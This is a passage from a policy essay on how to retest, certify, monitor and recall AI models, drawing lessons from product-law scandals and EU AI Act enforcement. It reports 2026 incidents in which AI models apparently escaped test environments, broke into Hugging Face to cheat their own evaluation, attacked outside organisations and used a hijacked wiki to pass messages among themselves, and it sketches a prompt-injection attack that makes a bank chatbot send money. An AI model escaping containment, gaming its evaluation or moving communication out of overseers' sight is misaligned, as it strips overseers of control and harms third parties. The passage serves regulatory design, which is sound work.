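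Developers often try out a new version on a small share of users, so one sample may not be enough. If 5% of accounts get a different version, a tester with 50 randomly assigned accounts has about an 8% chance of missing it (0.95^50). The law should require developers to list every version in use.

Under Decision 768/2008, a type-examination certificate must identify the approved type and state any conditions on its validity. An AI certificate should likewise name the version, languages, tools and safeguards that the testers examined. Stating these limits in small print isn't enough. Celotex warned in its brochures that the test result applied only to the wall described, but the description was false and the headline implied that the foam suited any tall building. A law could require developers who advertise a pass to state its limits in the same place, for instance "tested in English, without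 access to payments".

**Reassessment after a change.** The same decision requires a manufacturer to tell its notified body about any modification that may affect the product's compliance, and to get further approval. The weakness is that the manufacturer decides which modifications "may affect" compliance. Kingspan's technical director expected the old and new foams to burn similarly because their chemistry was similar, and the company began selling the new one before it had finished the fire tests. AI developers should therefore log every change, including those they consider harmless, so that a tester can pick some to check.

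### The AI Act's rule on substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which AESIA reproduces in its guide, requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system that has already had one, even if the system stays with its current user. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

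The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change isn't substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Suppose software for ranking job applicants learns from recruiters' decisions every month. The provider could set out what data the software will learn from, how far its results may shift, and which tests each update must pass. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment. The software would need a new assessment if the provider offered it for choosing whom to dismiss, because its purpose would be different.

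Without the exception, the ranking software would need twelve assessments a year. But a plan stating only that "the model may be retrained to improve performance" would exempt almost any change. The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes, including how the provider will keep the system compliant. For most listed high-risk uses, however, the provider does its own assessment, so no outsider has to approve the plan before the system goes on sale. A drafter should require numerical limits in the plan and a full reassessment whenever an update exceeds them.

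Article 43(4) doesn't cover general-purpose models, and Article 55 doesn't specify when their providers must repeat adversarial testing. Under the Code of Practice, signatories update their risk assessment when they have reason to think it no longer holds, which again leaves the first judgement to the developer.

### One chatbot, three changes

Suppose testers attack a bank's chatbot in March. It answers questions in English and can look up balances, but can't move money. It gives forbidden replies to 10 of their 1,000 prompts (1%). By June, three things have changed.

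| Month | Change | New weights? | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The bank rewrites the hidden instructions to make the tone friendlier | No | Rerun saved attacks automatically |
| May | The chatbot can make payments of up to €500 | No | New attacks on accounts and payments, before launch |
| June | The bank switches to a version of the model with further training | Yes | Full retest with new prompts |

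The April change gives attackers no new powers, so a full retest would be excessive. But a chatbot told to be friendlier may also become more willing to comply, so the bank should rerun the attacks that worked in March and a random sample of those that didn't. The rerun has to be large enough to detect a change. If the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, comparing 1,000 independent prompts in each month would show a statistically significant rise only about 45% of the time. With 3,000 in each month, that rises to almost 90%.

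The May change is the most dangerous, although the weights are the same as in March. A hidden instruction in a document could previously make the chatbot reveal a balance, and now it might make the chatbot send €500 to a thief. The March testers had no reason to try to trigger a payment, so rerunning their attacks wouldn't test for this. Their findings on unrelated matters, such as advice on tax fraud, can still be used.

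The June version needs a full retest because further training can weaken refusals on subjects where the developer did not intend to change the model's behavior. The prompts must be new because the developer may have trained the model on the March prompts.

The bank should compare each version with the one tested in March as well as with the one just before it. Otherwise, if the rules allowed the failure rate to rise by half a percentage point per update, it could go from 1% to 6% in ten updates without triggering a retest.

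Companies should be allowed to make urgent repairs before testing them. If someone discovers in late June how to empty customers' accounts, the bank should block the attack at once and test the repair within, say, a week. Requiring the test first would leave customers exposed to a known danger.

### Testing before internal use

Product law mostly applies when a maker sells a product or puts it into service. That works for a safety harness, because a prototype in a workshop endangers few people. But an AI developer may use a new model to write software or run experiments for months before releasing it. During that time, someone could steal the model, or it could damage systems it has permission to change. The British AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026 showed that agents can reach outsiders even during a test.

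The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. S.5061 requires access only 21 days before release, so it could leave months of internal use untested. The FRONTIER Act does better by including internal models in the verifier's reviews. But those reviews happen only every six months, so a model could be in use for most of that time before anyone outside the company looked at it.

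A test of the release version doesn't cover internal use either, since staff may work with a version that has fewer filters and more powerful tools. A law could require developers to run a short test before letting a new model act unsupervised on their main code or the open internet, and the full test before release. The requirement should exempt running the model in an isolated test environment, since developers can't test a model without running it.

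### Staying outside the rules

A company can also avoid a retest by arranging its product so that the law doesn't apply. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how firms might do this under the AI Act while obeying its wording. It gives the example of Chrysler, which designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck instead of a passenger car so that it would face looser environmental rules.

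An AI company could try to escape the Act's scope, for example by having a person outside the EU read the model's output and send customers a decision presented as human. It could describe commercial work as research, or release a model under an open-source licence, to use the Act's exemptions. It could also move its product into a less regulated category, for example by marketing a system for marking exams, which is high-risk, as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. Companies have a reason to try, since Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 or add up to 17% to development costs.

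Some of these strategies would probably fail. Yew and colleagues suggest that a system that only advises people might fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but that definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. They acknowledge that few attempts to avoid the Act have been documented so far, so their list is more useful for checking a draft law than as evidence of what companies do.

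The AI Act's compute thresholds create similar incentives. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Yet a small amount of further training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. A drafter should therefore base retesting requirements on what a change lets the model do, regardless of how much computing power the change took. The law could also treat a product as intended for any use that the company advertises or knowingly supports, and require companies to file their reasons for claiming an exemption.

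### Whether constant change makes certification meaningless

Weekly changes to a product can quickly put its certificate out of date. Developers can fairly use this to argue against certifying a brand name indefinitely, but it is a weaker argument against certifying a specific version with an expiry date. K15's formula changed far less often than a chatbot does, but its certificate still misled buyers for years because Kingspan concealed the change and the BBA didn't check.

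The amount of work also depends on how many changes need a full test. A company that updates its chatbot every week produces 52 versions a year. If a full test takes one team three weeks, testing them all would take 156 weeks of work, or three teams working every week of the year. If only four versions need a full test and automated reruns are enough for the rest, the full tests take 12 weeks. Customers with the most to lose, such as banks and hospitals, could also insist on a fixed version and switch only after testers had examined its replacement.

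The objection is strongest for systems that learn from each conversation or act on whatever they find online, because their behaviour can change without any decision by the developer. Testing such a system on one day cannot establish everything it will do three months later. A certificate could still cover limits the developer has built around the system, such as a €500 cap on payments that the model cannot raise. Testers can attack that cap directly, and the result stays useful as long as the cap and the software that enforces it remain the same.

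## Checking products after approval and acting on failures

A test before sale covers a few samples at one time, and some faults appear only after years of use or in conditions the laboratory didn't reproduce. EU product law therefore also requires makers to collect evidence about how their products perform in use, such as complaints and repair records, and to act on it. This is called post-market monitoring. Public authorities must also check products already on sale, which is called market surveillance.

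The test before sale also becomes less useful if nobody carries out these duties. A manufacturer that expects no later checks only has to pass the laboratory test once. It can change the product afterwards, as PIP did with its gel, or design it to behave well only in the laboratory, as Volkswagen did.

### Why nobody looked for defeat devices

After Volkswagen admitted its cheating, the European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into how the EU measured car emissions. The committee reported in 2017 that no EU or national authority had searched for defeat devices before September 2015. EU law had banned the devices for years, and the Commission's own scientists had measured high NOx emissions on the road.

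National authorities and technical services ran only the standard laboratory tests, which defeat devices are designed to help cars pass. Officials mostly blamed the difference between laboratory and road emissions on an unrealistic test. That was partly true, so they worked on a better test and didn't investigate whether some carmakers were also breaking the law. The Commission regarded enforcement as the job of the member states, which didn't do it. Until 2016, carmakers didn't have to tell the authorities how their emission-control software worked.

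An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. If a chatbot behaves worse with customers than it did in tests, the regulator can always find an innocent explanation, such as customers asking questions that weren't in the tests. A law could require the regulator to investigate any gap above a certain size, even when an innocent explanation seems likely.

An authority that did find a problem could do little about a car approved in another country. Under the directive then in force, only the country that had approved a vehicle could withdraw the approval. Other countries could ask it to investigate, and could refuse for up to six months to register new vehicles that posed a serious risk. In 2016 German officials reported that the emission controls in some Fiat diesels cut back after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the laboratory test lasted. Italy, which had approved the cars, did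 not accept that they broke the law. The Commission tried to mediate, then began legal proceedings against Italy in May 2017.

### One test for every 40,000 vehicles

Regulation 2018/858 lets any member state act on an unsafe or non-compliant vehicle, even if another country approved it. The country's authority can order the maker to correct the problem and restrict sales in its territory if the maker doesn't. If another member state objects, the Commission decides. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle, but only if no member state has already penalised the same breach.

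Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country that registered 3 million vehicles must therefore carry out 75 tests. If each test takes a random model and 5% of models fail, the authority will find at least one failure about 98% of the time (1 − 0.95^75). But if there are 1,000 models on the market, any given failing model has less than an 8% chance of being picked.

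The authority is less likely to find a defeat device, because only a fifth of the required tests have to cover emissions. If it did just those 15 tests and 5% of models had illegal emissions, it would have about a 54% chance of finding at least one of them. A particular model with a defeat device would have a 1.5% chance of being tested.

The chance of being tested affects how large a fine has to be. Suppose cheating saves a maker €1,000 per car. With a 1.5% chance of a test that year, the maximum fine of €30,000 adds an expected cost of only €450 per car. Checks in other countries and later years raise the chance of detection, but the quota alone is a weak deterrent. Authorities are much more likely to catch cheating if they test suspicious models. If complaints, fuel meters or roadside sensors narrowed the search to 50 models that included the cheating one, 15 tests would have a 30% chance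 of catching it.

### What the checks have found

Some of the most revealing checks came before the quota existed. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests, Germany tested 53 diesel models, and several makers agreed to recall a total of about 630,000 cars. In 2018, after further investigation, Germany ordered Daimler to recall Mercedes diesels in a case that affected 774,000 vehicles across Europe.

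Britain tested 37 diesel models and found no device like Volkswagen's in other makers' cars. Yet the newest models, approved under a NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, averaged about 500 when driven on a track. Investigators can therefore find that cars emit far more than the limit without being able to prove that anyone broke the law, especially if the law has a loosely worded exception for protecting the engine.

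The later checks under the 2018 regulation are harder to turn into a failure rate for the whole market, because authorities choose some vehicles on suspicion of a problem and test for different things, including brakes and lights as well as emissions. Choosing suspect vehicles is the right way to catch offenders, but a regulator that also wants to know whether the market is improving should pick some vehicles at random and publish those results separately.

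### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen sold far more of the affected diesels in Europe than in the United States, but paid much larger penalties in the United States.

| | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars covered by the penalties | About 590,000 | 10.7 million worldwide |
| Criminal and civil penalties | $4.3 billion | €1 billion |
| Penalty per car | About $7,300 | About €93 |
| Main settlement with owners | Up to $10 billion for buybacks and compensation | Up to €830 million, at €1,350 to €6,257 per owner |

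Only €5 million of the German sum was a fine, the most the law allowed for the offence. Prosecutors took the other €995 million to recover profit from the scheme. Other European authorities imposed smaller penalties, including a €5 million fine from Italy's competition authority. The inquiry found that most member states had not set penalties likely to deter a car maker.

American law let the authorities seek penalties for each vehicle, but US regulators' power to withhold certification from new models was probably more useful. They told Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions of the earlier ones, and the company soon admitted to using the device. An AI developer could drag out an argument over a model it already plans to replace, so a regulator would be in a stronger position if it could hold back the next model.

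The EU's new maximum penalty would come to €3 billion for 100,000 cars. That is serious even for a large manufacturer, if the Commission is willing to impose it.

### What the courts added

In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that carmakers could not justify a defeat device by arguing that it reduced wear or kept the engine clean. The court built on that decision in 2022 when it ruled against the "thermal window". In November 2022 it also held that environmental groups must be able to challenge a vehicle approval in court. That right matters because an authority that has approved a product may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

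Compensation for buyers took longer. In March 2023, seven and a half years after Volkswagen's admission, the Court of Justice ruled in a case against Mercedes-Benz that EU vehicle law protects individual buyers, so a buyer harmed by an illegal defeat device must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer was only negligent. Germany's highest civil court then set the usual amount at 5% to 15% of the purchase price, or €1,500 to €4,500 for a €30,000 car. In August 2025 the Court of Justice added that manufacturers could not escape liability by pointing to the type-approval. Under an AI law, passing the official test should likewise be no defence for a developer that knew, or should have known, about a fault the test missed.

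### Other goods and the planned European Product Act

Regulation 2019/1020 has governed market surveillance of most other goods since July 2021. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, buy samples under a false identity, take products apart and have listings for dangerous products removed from websites. There is no general minimum number of tests, so the amount of checking depends largely on how much each country is willing to spend.

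There are too many products for EU authorities to test them all. About 12 million low-value parcels entered the EU every day in 2024, so testing even one in 100,000 would require 120 tests a day. Many of the sellers are also outside the EU, so EU authorities can't easily fine them.

The Commission plans to address this in a European Product Act, which would also revise the conformity assessment framework. In June, the European consumer organisation BEUC published a checklist for the act, *Towards the EU Product Act*, which asks for more enforcement at EU level, better national surveillance and liability for online marketplaces. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes major import overhaul* (2026) reported on a draft import law that included marketplace liability, centralised enforcement and a fee to fund market surveillance. The reform was still pending in early October, when the TÜV-Verband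 proposed broadening the Commission's planned European surveillance agency into one for product compliance. The TÜV-Verband's members sell testing and certification, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their complaint that countries apply the same rules differently matches what happened with cars.

A surveillance fee would suit AI too, because a regulator that depends on the general budget may have too little money for checks.

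### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a plan for monitoring those systems throughout their lifetime. Providers must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform and whether they still comply with the law. For example, a company selling exam-marking software might track how often teachers overturn its marks.

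Article 73 requires these providers to report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them. They must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This rule needs to be applied carefully to software, because a developer may have to block an attack within minutes. A sensible solution is to let developers repair the system at once, provided they keep an exact copy of the faulty version and its logs.

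Neither article will have much effect until December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply. Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives its signatories deadlines for these reports.

| What happened | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
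| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Dangerous behaviour without measurable harm | None | None |

The missing deadline in the last row has already caused confusion. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has shown any measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had established that the company's leadership knew about it weeks earlier.

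OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when it received it. "Incident reports are not just a tick-box," said the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who expects companies to be precise about the measures they plan to take. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that the AI industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such behaviour and has promised a framework. Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

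A drafter should define reportable incidents by what the model did as well as by the harm that followed. The law could require developers to report within five days whenever a model leaves its test environment, gains access it was not given or evades monitoring. Luck often decides whether a fault causes an accident, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near misses. The reports should also go to the outside testers. TÜV Rheinland never saw the French agency's reports of ruptured implants, and an AI tester who doesn't know how a model has misbehaved in use will waste time testing for the wrong problems.

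Reporting duties don't catch every failure, because a company can't report failures it hasn't noticed and may not want to report those it has. The AI Office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers, a complaints tool and a separate channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The wiki case suggests that outside researchers need a similar channel and legal protection, since they may be the first to see what an escaped agent has done.

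### What the AI Office can do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's enforcement powers, in force since August 2026, as a sequence. The Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and then request measures from the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding.

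The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules and gives the Commission strong powers of access. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The developer must not impose technical limits that hinder a proper evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluators' work, so that it can't train on their prompts.

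When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but doesn't choose one. This is much closer to the arrangement in Gujarat, where the researchers assigned the auditors, than to EU product testing, where the manufacturer usually chooses its notified body.

The AI Office seems to have fewer people than these powers require. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

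Unlike vehicle inspectors, however, the office doesn't have to rely on random samples. If there are 40 new models a year and each check takes three weeks, as assumed earlier, three teams could check every model once. A law could therefore require at least one unannounced check of each model a year, rather than a quota that leaves most of the market untested.

### The first requests and the incidents of summer 2026

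On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and were a preliminary step before any investigation. The office asked about protection against security threats, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. Its safety unit has about 40 people, little more than one for each company it questioned.

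By then the office also had urgent cases. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a test environment. Stan reports that they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

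OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 9 October the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about loss of control of models. In early December the Commission was officially still assessing the companies' replies, but it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

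This is fairly quick compared with the diesel scandal, in which US regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. But developers replace their models every few months, so even a quick case may outlast the model involved. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem or switched to another model. An investigation should therefore examine how the company contains and monitors all its models. Pandit suggests that regulators could, for example, restrict models' internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problems.

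The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Penalizing that failure would be a useful first case, because the regulator would only have to prove that the report was due and wasn't filed, not how dangerous the model was. If companies can skip reports without consequences, the regulator will lose its main source of information about failures that outsiders can't see.

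### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies' best legal defence is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the Act as product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". He told Soares that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it never released.

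The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's research exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exclusion is aimed at planned trials, so it may not apply to an agent that got out by accident.

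The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was for sale. But it fits the text less well, because a duty that begins before release is hard to reconcile with an exemption that lasts until then. Sol's involvement may help the Commission if OpenAI had already put the version in the test on the EU market. Other legislatures can avoid the dispute by stating that the duties to contain a model and report incidents begin when its developer first runs it with access to tools or a network.

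### Who can stop a release

| Who | Before release | After release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Decides under its own risk criteria | Can switch off a model that runs on its own computers |
| European Commission | Can block a general-purpose model in urgent cases if it appears to break the Act | Can request restrictions, withdrawal or recall, and fine the provider |
| Notified body | Can refuse a certificate for some high-risk systems | Can suspend or withdraw the certificate |
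| National authorities | No general approval role | Can restrict, withdraw or recall high-risk systems |

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a formal case, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission also needs at least initial evidence of a breach, so it might struggle to block a model for being dangerous if the developer had done every required test and reported the alarming results honestly.

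A developer might also challenge this power in court, because the Commission created it in implementing rules it wrote itself. The developer could argue that only Parliament and the member states can create such a power, much as three cities argued about the conformity factors for cars. Legislators elsewhere should put the emergency power in the law itself and let the regulator use it when testers have produced one of the forbidden outcomes, whether or not the developer broke any other rule.

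Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Regnier said publicly on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The AI Office's usual approach is gentler, and the European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice".

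Dialogue with the developer is often the fastest way to get a fault repaired, because the developer understands the model best. But a developer can also use dialogue to delay, as Volkswagen did. A law could limit it to, say, 30 days for a serious fault, after which the regulator must either order a measure or publish its reasons for not ordering one.

In the United States, the breach at Hugging Face led to a bipartisan bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026).

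### Recalling a model

A developer can recall a model that runs on its own computers within minutes by cutting off every user, whereas a car maker has to find each owner and persuade them to visit a garage. Protecting customers who depend on the model is harder. If a hospital uses it to sort urgent messages, a sudden shutdown could do more harm than the fault.

Developers should therefore keep an earlier, tested version ready to take over, and show the regulator once a year that they can switch to it. Some faults don't require a full shutdown. If attackers can make a bank's chatbot send them money, the regulator can order the bank to disable payments and leave the rest running. The order should cover every version that has the fault, including those built by further training. Otherwise, the developer could keep selling the same model under a new name. Kingspan did the reverse when it sold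 a new foam under the old foam's name.

None of this works once a developer has published the weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in 2025, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). A regulator can warn companies known to use the model and order the developer and hosting platforms to remove the files, which stops most new downloads. But if people have downloaded 200,000 copies and delete 95% of them when asked, 10,000 remain, and those who keep them are likely to include people who want to misuse the model. Germany could threaten to take unrepaired Volkswagens off the road because it had a register of their owners, but nobody has such a register for downloaded models.

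For open weights, the test before release therefore has to catch the faults that a recall could address in other products. Testers should also try to remove the model's refusals through further training, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. The law could also require developers to host the model on their own computers for a period, such as three months, before releasing the weights. Outsiders could then look for serious faults while the developer could still withdraw the model. Supporters of open models may object that the delay would hold back researchers and small companies, which often rely on published weights because they can't afford the alternatives. This is a real drawback, so the waiting period should apply only to models whose abilities approach those of the most capable hosted ones, since less capable models add little to what people can already download.
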